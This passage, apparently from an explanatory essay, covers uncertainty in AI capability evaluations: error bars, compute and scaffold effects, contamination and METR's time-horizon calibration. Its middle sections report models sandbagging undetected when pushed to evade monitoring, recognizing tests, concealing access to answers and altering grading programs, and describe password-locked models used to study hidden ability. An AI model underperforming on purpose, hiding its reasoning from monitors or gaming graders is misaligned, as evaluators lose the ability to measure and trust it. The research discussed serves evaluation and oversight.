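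The NIST researchers tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM and the simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMM's intervals were the narrowest and the simple average's were the widest. The GLMM gains this precision by making extra assumptions about the data, which the evaluator has to check. It also estimates how hard each question is. The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to what the models found difficult. Hacking exercises that an evaluator labels "expert" may therefore not be the hard ones for an AI model.

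The GLMM also divides the variance of the results into a between-question share, which arises because some questions are harder than others, and a within-question share, which arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and questions about whether logical arguments are valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, and their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. These two differences occur together because right-or-wrong answers with an average of 83% have a total variance of 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14, so a larger share between questions leaves less within them.

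The shares affect how dangerous a model is as well as the error bars on its score. Suppose model A solves half of a set of exercises every time and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance on every exercise at every attempt. Both score 50%. An attacker who can try each exercise eight times would still solve only half of them with A, but 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, with B. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws the same distinction from a customer's point of view, arguing that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to deal with than failures on different tasks each time. An attacker would have the opposite preference. If a threshold doesn't specify the number of attempts, this difference is part of its definitional uncertainty.

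### Fifty questions, eight runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the variance of an average score over n questions with k runs each:

variance of the average = (B + W/k) / n

B is the variance between questions, and W is the average variance within a question. Running each question more times shrinks only the W term, while adding questions shrinks both terms.

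In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 50 questions and one run, the variance is (1/12 + 1/6)/50 = 0.005, and its square root, the standard uncertainty, is 7.1 percentage points. With eight runs, the variance is (1/12 + 1/48)/50 = 0.0021 and the standard uncertainty is 4.6 points. The table shows the results for other designs.

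| Design | Uncertainty for these questions only | Uncertainty for all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 1 run | 5.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 50 questions, 8 runs | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 questions, unlimited runs | 0 | 4.1 points |
| 400 questions, 1 run | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

After eight runs, the differences between questions account for 80% of the remaining variance, so further runs on the same questions can only reduce the uncertainty from 4.6 points to 4.1. The last row has 400 answers, as the second does, but spreads them over eight times as many questions, which nearly halves the uncertainty. An evaluator who has 400 answers to 50 questions and treats them as 400 independent results will report 2.5 points when the correct figure is 4.6. New questions usually cost more than extra runs. An expert can take days to build a good hacking exercise, while another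 run costs a few dollars.

Related questions make a score even less certain. Ten exercises built on the same piece of software give less information than ten independent ones, and METR's software tasks have the same problem. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one.

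The split between B and W has to be measured for each test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examined tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, ran 213 scenarios five times each on four systems, and the variance between runs exceeded the variance between scenarios on all nine of its metrics. Repeating the runs is worth the cost for tests like these.

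Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reaches a similar conclusion from millions of answers, but for the difference between two models that take the same test. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-question variance cancels. On a 164-question programming test, pairing the answers and averaging over runs cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A threshold is normally a fixed score, so comparing a model with it doesn't cancel this variance. If evaluators had a reference model known to be at the threshold, they could run both models on the same questions and get most of the benefit.

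Some evaluators try to remove run-to-run variance by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. This works poorly, since Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero. Miller shows that it can also be counterproductive. On a true-or-false test with the even spread above, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. The within-question variance disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 50 questions, the uncertainty is back at 7.1 points, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

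The obvious way to estimate run-to-run variance is to run the whole test five times and measure the spread of the five totals. Wang instead recommends computing the variance across runs within each question, then averaging over questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the obvious method's estimate was about 500 times as variable as that of Wang's method. Readers can only use Wang's method if the developer publishes results question by question, and sometimes they get far less. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left out even the number of items in an internal test of hallucination. Readers outside the company need that number to calculate an error bar.

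### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have only a few dozen tasks, and their scores are often near 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is least accurate.

For right-or-wrong answers, an evaluator estimates the standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. If a model fails all 50 tasks, the standard error is 0 and the 95% interval has no width. If it solves 49 of 50, the interval runs from 94% to 102%. The method is unreliable on small tests in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known success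 rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often on smaller tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval is an old formula that stays between 0% and 100%. For 49 successes out of 50 it runs from about 90% to 99.6%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, and after s successes in n questions yields the distribution

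Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the central 95% interval of this distribution reaches up to 7%. A success rate within that interval can still be dangerous, because an attacker with a 3% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Both methods assume independent answers, so an evaluator can't enter 50 questions with eight runs each as n = 400. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustered data also fails on small tests. They prefer a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster, which is similar to NIST's GLMM.

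None of this helps when a test is too easy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The longest task in its narrow suite takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the suite's longest tasks nearly every time, so the upper error bars on their estimates became very large. The results could show that the models had reached that level, but gave almost no information about how far beyond it they were.

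### Scores that are too low

A score is too low when evaluators do not bring out the model's full ability. The most easily measured cause is a small computing budget, which evaluators usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They also let the models summarize earlier work when their memory filled up and submit up to 999 answers. They ran each task ten times per model, and in only five of those runs they told the model whether each answer was correct.

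| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
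| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 tasks, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. The gains in software are small partly because the comparison starts from the usual budgets, which are already large there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The scoring was also lenient, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. On the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The lenient rule is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but much less reasonable for medical advice.

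Cyber tasks show the largest effects. McFadyen and colleagues included data from ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular had noticed this earlier. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated that the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A budget cap cuts off the longest tasks first because tasks that take people longer require more tokens.

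The scaffold, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and organizes its work into steps, can matter as much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models under a plan registered in advance, using 139 tasks for general-purpose assistants with three attempts each. With Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so not all of the difference is due to how the scaffolds organized the work. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder tasks, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic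 models, had the largest gap among them with the defective runs excluded.

Further training is the third source of gains, and outside evaluators often cannot try it. In an early experiment, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 had raised its performance on agent tasks by 26 points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and computing budget added less. Someone who steals a model's weights can train it further, so an evaluator who varies only the prompts and tools may miss the largest source of gains.

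### Models that recognize the test

Unlike a thermometer, a language model can infer from its input that someone is testing it, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging".

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. These results are evidence that Astra can sandbag when induced to, but they leave open whether it ever does so unprompted. They also weaken the easiest defense, which is to read the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging.

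Developers have better data on how often models recognize tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", chain-of-thought reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, and says the model does not always verbalize them. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

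Unspoken awareness is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from the model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. Of the individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous turns, someone who read only the text would have caught about one in seven of the turns that showed awareness.

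Anthropic considered 29% low enough, together with other evidence, to trust its assessment of that model's behavior. It had been less confident about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining that it withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios because Haiku 4.5 recognized them as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the model's behavior to be representative.

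These figures come mostly from tests of how models behave, such as whether they would blackmail someone, and are hard to apply to capability tests. A model that recognizes a behavioral test may act better than it otherwise would. A model that recognizes a capability test might hold back, try harder, or do nothing different. We therefore can't infer the size or direction of the error in a hacking score from an awareness rate of 29%.

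### Scores that are too high

If the test questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may recall a solution it couldn't have worked out. NIST's testing program, which started in July 2026, keeps its data away from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Direct measurements of the effect are scarce because developers seldom disclose what was in the training data. One indirect method is to compare scores on old and new questions. *AssayBench* (2026) did this for predictions of the results of laboratory screens for the effects of genes. On the newest screens, the language models lost more of their accuracy than a neural network trained specifically for the task. If the new screens were just harder, one might expect both to lose about the same share. The larger drop is consistent with the language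 models having been trained on papers related to the older screens, but doesn't prove it. Recalled answers still matter for a weapons threshold, because a model can pass on to a user a published protocol it has memorized. Such answers overstate the model's reasoning but perhaps not its usefulness to an attacker.

A model can also cheat, for example by finding the file that contains the correct answer or by changing the program that checks its work. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, under instances of covering up wrongdoing, Anthropic lists a case in which the model concealed that it had had access to the true answer. Evaluators can read the transcripts and discard such successes. But in a cyber test, breaking into the grading program may take real hacking skill, and scoring the attempt as a failure discards evidence of that skill. Grading mistakes can also raise or lower a score.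 The Princeton researchers found errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark that penalized agents for correct solutions.

Searching for good elicitation can also push scores upward. Suppose an evaluator tries eight equally good scaffolds on 50 questions, with one run each, and reports the best result. Given the 5.8 points of run-to-run uncertainty in the table above, that result will be about 8 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another. Reuel and Hardy suspect that companies create a similar problem by rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores look good.

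### Correcting a score

Under the GUM, a laboratory that recognizes a significant systematic effect, which pushes results in one direction, and can estimate its size corrects the result and includes the correction's uncertainty in the uncertainty budget. Suppose the chemist finds, using solutions of known strength, that 4% of the iron sticks to the glass, give or take 1%. She divides her 5.0 milligrams per liter by 0.96 and reports 5.2. Her standard uncertainty rises from 0.15 to about 0.17. The correction is worth making because she knows its size much more precisely than the original value.

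The correction for elicitation, by contrast, can account for most of the uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 40% on Humanity's Last Exam at the usual budget, with a standard uncertainty of 4.6 points. Adding McFadyen and colleagues' average gain would raise the estimate to about 52%. If the spread of ±10.4 points represents what an evaluator knows about a new model's gain, the combined uncertainty is √(4.6² + 10.4²), or 11.4 points, and the correction accounts for 84% of the variance. A symmetric distribution is also wrong here because it gives some probability to a negative gain, and a larger budget cannot lower the score under that scoring rule. A distribution with a long upper tail would fit better, and can be used in a Monte Carlo calculation.

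The size of an elicitation correction arguably cannot be known, because nobody has observed the best result a determined user could get. AISI says that a score still rising when the evaluation stops is only a lower bound. Its cyber results rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. If each doubling adds 3 points, five doublings, from 50 million to 1.6 billion tokens, would add 15, though no one knows whether the trend continues that far. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so at the same prices the larger runs would cost roughly $300 to $2,000 each, which is little for a serious attacker. Corrections estimated on older models may also be too small for new ones, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher performance at large budgets.

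The objection holds for the unlimited maximum, but it is weaker when the specification names a budget, such as the four weeks of work by five engineers suggested for the doubled-pace threshold. An evaluator can then run some of the tests at the full budget, measure the gain, and use it to adjust the scores on the rest. AISI is working on methods of this kind, including forecasts of higher-budget runs from lower-budget ones and a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. The evaluator still needs a Type B judgment about the effect of tricks the engineers did not think of, because leaving that effect out of the uncertainty budget amounts to claiming that it is zero.

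### Models whose ability is known

Sandbagging is hard to handle this way, because more computing power does not help if the model is holding back. The best approach is similar to the chemist's, who measured her losses with solutions of known strength. Developers could build models of known ability, make them hide it, and see how much of it an elicitation team recovers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the first step as constructing a model that conservatively represents how an untrusted model might behave, for example by underperforming in the evaluation.

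Suppose a developer records ten models' scores on a set of hacking tasks, then trains each model to fail those tasks unless the prompt contains a password. A separate team, which doesn't know the passwords, then tries to get the highest scores it can from the models. If the team's scores fall short of the recorded ones by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the correction for a new model that behaves in the same way is +8 points. The correction's standard uncertainty is 5 × √(1 + 1/10), or 5.2 points, which accounts for the differences between models and the small number tested. An evaluator could include this figure in an uncertainty budget alongside the other components.

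This correction holds only if the new model behaves like the password-locked ones. Training may break a password lock more easily than it changes a model that decides through reasoning to underperform and adapts to the team's methods. The recorded scores also include only the ability that somebody elicited before adding the lock, so the experiment measures hidden ability but misses ability that nobody has found. A model that is not sandbagging needs no such correction, so the evaluator also has to estimate the probability that the model is sandbagging. If that probability is 10%, the distribution has a large hump at no correction and a small one around +8 points, and its average of +0.8 points matches neither case.

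OpenAI's adversarial tests of Astra are a partial version of this experiment. The researchers induced the underperformance, so they knew it was there, but their monitors missed it. Until someone shows that another method catches such cases, a clean result from the monitors is weak grounds for shrinking the second hump.

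## Calibrating test scores against human working time

A test score corrected for weak elicitation or leaked answers is still a percentage of some set of tasks. Chemists convert an instrument's reading (its indication) into a concentration by using standards of known concentration. METR has built the closest equivalent in AI testing. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and works out the task length at which the model fails half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this length as the 50% time horizon. The tasks with known human times are the standards, the model's success rates are the indications, and the horizon, in hours, is the measured value.

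### From success rates to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary mean. The AI model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR chooses the scaffold using a separate set of tasks, which avoids the upward bias from reporting the best of several results.

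The next step is to fit a curve. METR's Alexander Barry, in the research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), gives the formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in Epoch AI's index. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for any other success rate, one inverts the curve, as the chemist did with her straight line:

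t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.6, so the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks come in families, such as several variants of one debugging problem, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

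The chemist fits one curve and uses it for every later sample, but METR fits a new curve for each model, so every model must take the whole test. In this respect, METR's method is closer to the mineralogist's scratch test, with 228 tasks in place of the ten reference minerals. A model's horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole experiment by resampling the data. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 it has, returning each before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each task, in the same way. After each round of draws, it refits the curve and records the horizon. The middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many rounds form the interval.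 Drawing by family keeps the interval from being too narrow when related tasks succeed or fail together. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the 50% horizons of public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

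### The uncertainty in twelve hours

Barry's note examines what the bootstrap leaves out, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was then the model closest to the test's limit.

| Source of uncertainty | Size of the effect | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% shorter, 80% horizon up to twice as long | No |
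| Public tasks | 50% horizon similar without them for most models, 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | Partly, as a matter of task choice |
| Noise in the human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% shorter (0 to 60%), 80% horizon perhaps 20% longer (0 to 50%) | No |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear, probably within the interval | No |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from a second to more than a day, and they also differ in topic and messiness. If the ten-hour tasks happen to be mostly of a kind that a model is good at, its estimated horizon will be too long. METR could check this when it enlarged its task set in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals were wide and the two sets shared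 many tasks.

The shape of the curve matters because AI models occasionally fail very short tasks, where a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success. When METR fits the curve, a failure adds a larger penalty the higher the predicted success rate. The penalty is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) at a predicted rate of 50% and 6.9, ten times as much, at 99.9%. Because the fit minimizes the total penalty, failures on very short tasks make the whole curve shallower, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon.

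Barry showed how strong this effect is by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Among the models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 had such a large drop, because there were few tasks beyond its horizon to constrain the curve.

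He also tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. To compare them, he left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30% less than the published figure. Earlier in March, METR had already corrected a similar mistake by removing a penalty in its fitting procedure that pulled slopes toward zero. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

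The third row of the table concerns the roughly 15% of tasks whose statements and solutions are public, which a model could have seen in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cuts Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems, all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimization problems of this type. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. If so, it reflects the same uncertainty as the first row, and an evaluator who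 entered both rows at full size in an uncertainty budget would count part of that uncertainty twice.

Most of the alternatives give a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon. All of them stay within METR's interval for Opus 4.6, but they could still change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer had set a capability threshold at a 50% horizon of ten hours. Opus 4.6 would have crossed it by the published estimate, but not if the estimate had used a common slope for all models or only private tasks. A developer would therefore have to choose the curve and the task set before seeing the results.

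### Standards of uncertain length

METR's human times are much less certain than a chemist's calibration standards, whose concentrations are normally known more accurately than her photometer can measure them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, and that for 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. When METR introduced the set of 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

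Barry estimated the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of 4. The mean of four people's times is more accurate, and by the same estimate it is within a factor of about 1.65 in 80% of cases.

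Random errors in the standards bias the result instead of cancelling out. Some tasks are among the longest on the list because someone overestimated their length, so a model appears to succeed on 20-hour tasks when some of them really take 8 hours. The fitted curve then falls too gently, which makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long and 80% horizons in general too short.

METR cannot remove the noise from its human times, but it can add more. Barry used this in a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". In the simulation step, he multiplied the task lengths by random errors of the kind already present, refitted the curve, and repeated this 200 times for each of several amounts of extra noise. He then fitted a trend:

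horizon with extra noise / observed horizon = exp(cλ)

Here λ is the extra noise as a multiple of the existing noise, measured as variance, and c is the constant to be fitted. At λ = 0 the data are as METR collected them, and at λ = 1 they contain twice the noise. To extrapolate, Barry set λ to −1, which represents data with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published value. A drop of 36% corresponds to a c of about 0.45, which means that doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by about 56% on average. Removing the noise should shorten the horizon by the same factor, and dividing the published value of about 12 hours by 1.56 gives about 7.7 hours.

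The result depends on the trend continuing into a region where there are no data. In the simulations, adding roughly the existing amount of noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry concludes that accounting for the noise could reduce the model's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, but warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. Results from four different curves give some support for a correction of this size. Their horizons ranged from a little over 8 hours to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. However, all four share the same assumptions about the noise, so they would agree even if those assumptions were wrong.

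In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. This included uncertainty from tasks with only a few human attempts and from tasks that no human completed. The intervals became only 14% wider. If the widths are on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the variance rose by about 30%, since 1.14² is about 1.30. The choice of tasks still accounts for most of the total variance.

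Systematic errors in the human times have a much larger effect. Suppose that all the people METR hires take twice as long as the professionals a threshold refers to, so that every human time t is twice what it should be. METR's formula depends on t and the horizon h only through the difference log h − log t, so doubling every t also doubles h and leaves the fit equally good. The AI model's results therefore would not reveal the error. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the horizon for Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

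Some of this is definitional uncertainty, because the answer depends on which people the definition refers to. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in practice, since the people it hires know little about the project beforehand. It suggests reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. A developer who writes a threshold in hours therefore has to specify whose working time it refers to.

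Ignoring humans' failed attempts has the opposite effect and biases horizons downward. METR averages only the successful times, so a task looks shorter than it is if the people who struggled with it gave up. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 hours and two others give up after 8. METR's rule gives 4 hours. Even if the other two were just about to finish, the geometric mean of all four times would be 5.7 hours. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If this correction and the SIMEX correction could be multiplied, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 10 to 11 hours, close to the uncorrected estimate. Making only one of the two corrections could give a less accurate estimate than making neither.

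The rate of growth is much better established than the horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels when comparing two models. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

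A threshold is a fixed level, so a reliable growth rate does not settle whether a particular model has crossed it, but it does limit the error in the estimated date of crossing. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling. Four months is a long time for a developer that has to finish its safeguards before a release, but a short time for a government planning a law.

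### A flat stretch in the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of the time with a flexible function f, which can bend but never falls:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

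Each AI model has its own ability α, but all models share β and f. This is closer to the chemist's calibration than METR's method is, because one curve converts every model's ability into hours. In a more elaborate version, each task also has its own difficulty, scattered around f, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate from f in the same direction.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and roughly linear elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 5. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. This is one concrete form of the objection that capability has no interval scale.

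Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions were more accurate than a logistic curve with a common slope, by all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of the new horizons for those models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Those intervals don't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape, because METR fitted the same logistic shape in every round of the bootstrap. For most individual models the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new curve comes from all 26 models together. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

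The same analysis shows that repeated runs add little. If runs were independent, as the simple logistic model assumes, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task should be unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures, but 83% were. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of a task with a true 50% chance of success would all have the same result only 3% of the time. The 50% in "50% horizon" therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly luck within a task. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate version allows for this by giving less weight to repeated runs.

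Archaeologists have long worked with a calibration curve that has flat stretches. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after they die, half of what remains decays about every 5,730 years. A laboratory measures how much is left in a sample and converts this into a "radiocarbon age". That age would be right if the air had always contained the same share of carbon-14, but the share has varied. Researchers therefore measured wood they had dated by counting tree rings, and drew a curve of radiocarbon age against calendar date.

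This curve is nearly flat between about 800 and 400 BC, so a sample with a radiocarbon age of 2,450 years, give or take 30, could date from almost any time between about 750 and 410 BC. An equally precise reading of 2,650 years falls on a steep part of the curve, which narrows the date to about a century. In other places the curve goes down and up again, so one reading matches several separate periods. Because a single "plus or minus" cannot describe such a result, the laboratory's software calculates, for each calendar year, how probable the reading would be if the sample came from that year, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting distribution can be broad or have several peaks.

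The effect on time horizons is similar. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1 units in total. Suppose also that an evaluator knows a model's ability with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 units. If the best estimate corresponds to 3 hours, one standard uncertainty either way gives a range from 2.4 to 3.8 hours. If the best estimate is in the middle of the nearly flat stretch, the same uncertainty gives a range from 1.8 to 34 minutes.

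In a flat stretch, the result also depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed before the test. Radiocarbon laboratories usually treat every calendar year as equally probable beforehand. The equivalent in this example is to treat every horizon as equally probable on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 6% probability that the horizon exceeds 30 minutes. If the evaluator instead treats every level of ability as equally probable, that probability is 31%. On the steep parts of the curve, the two assumptions give almost the same answer. Radiocarbon laboratories publish the uncalibrated age and the name of the calibration curve along with the date, so that others can redo the conversion when a better curve appears.

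AI evaluators could do this too, because they know a model's ability better than the human working time it corresponds to. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α and plotted them over METR's published horizons, and the two sets of points were almost identical. So METR's chart may be accurate about ability but only roughly right about the hours on its axis.

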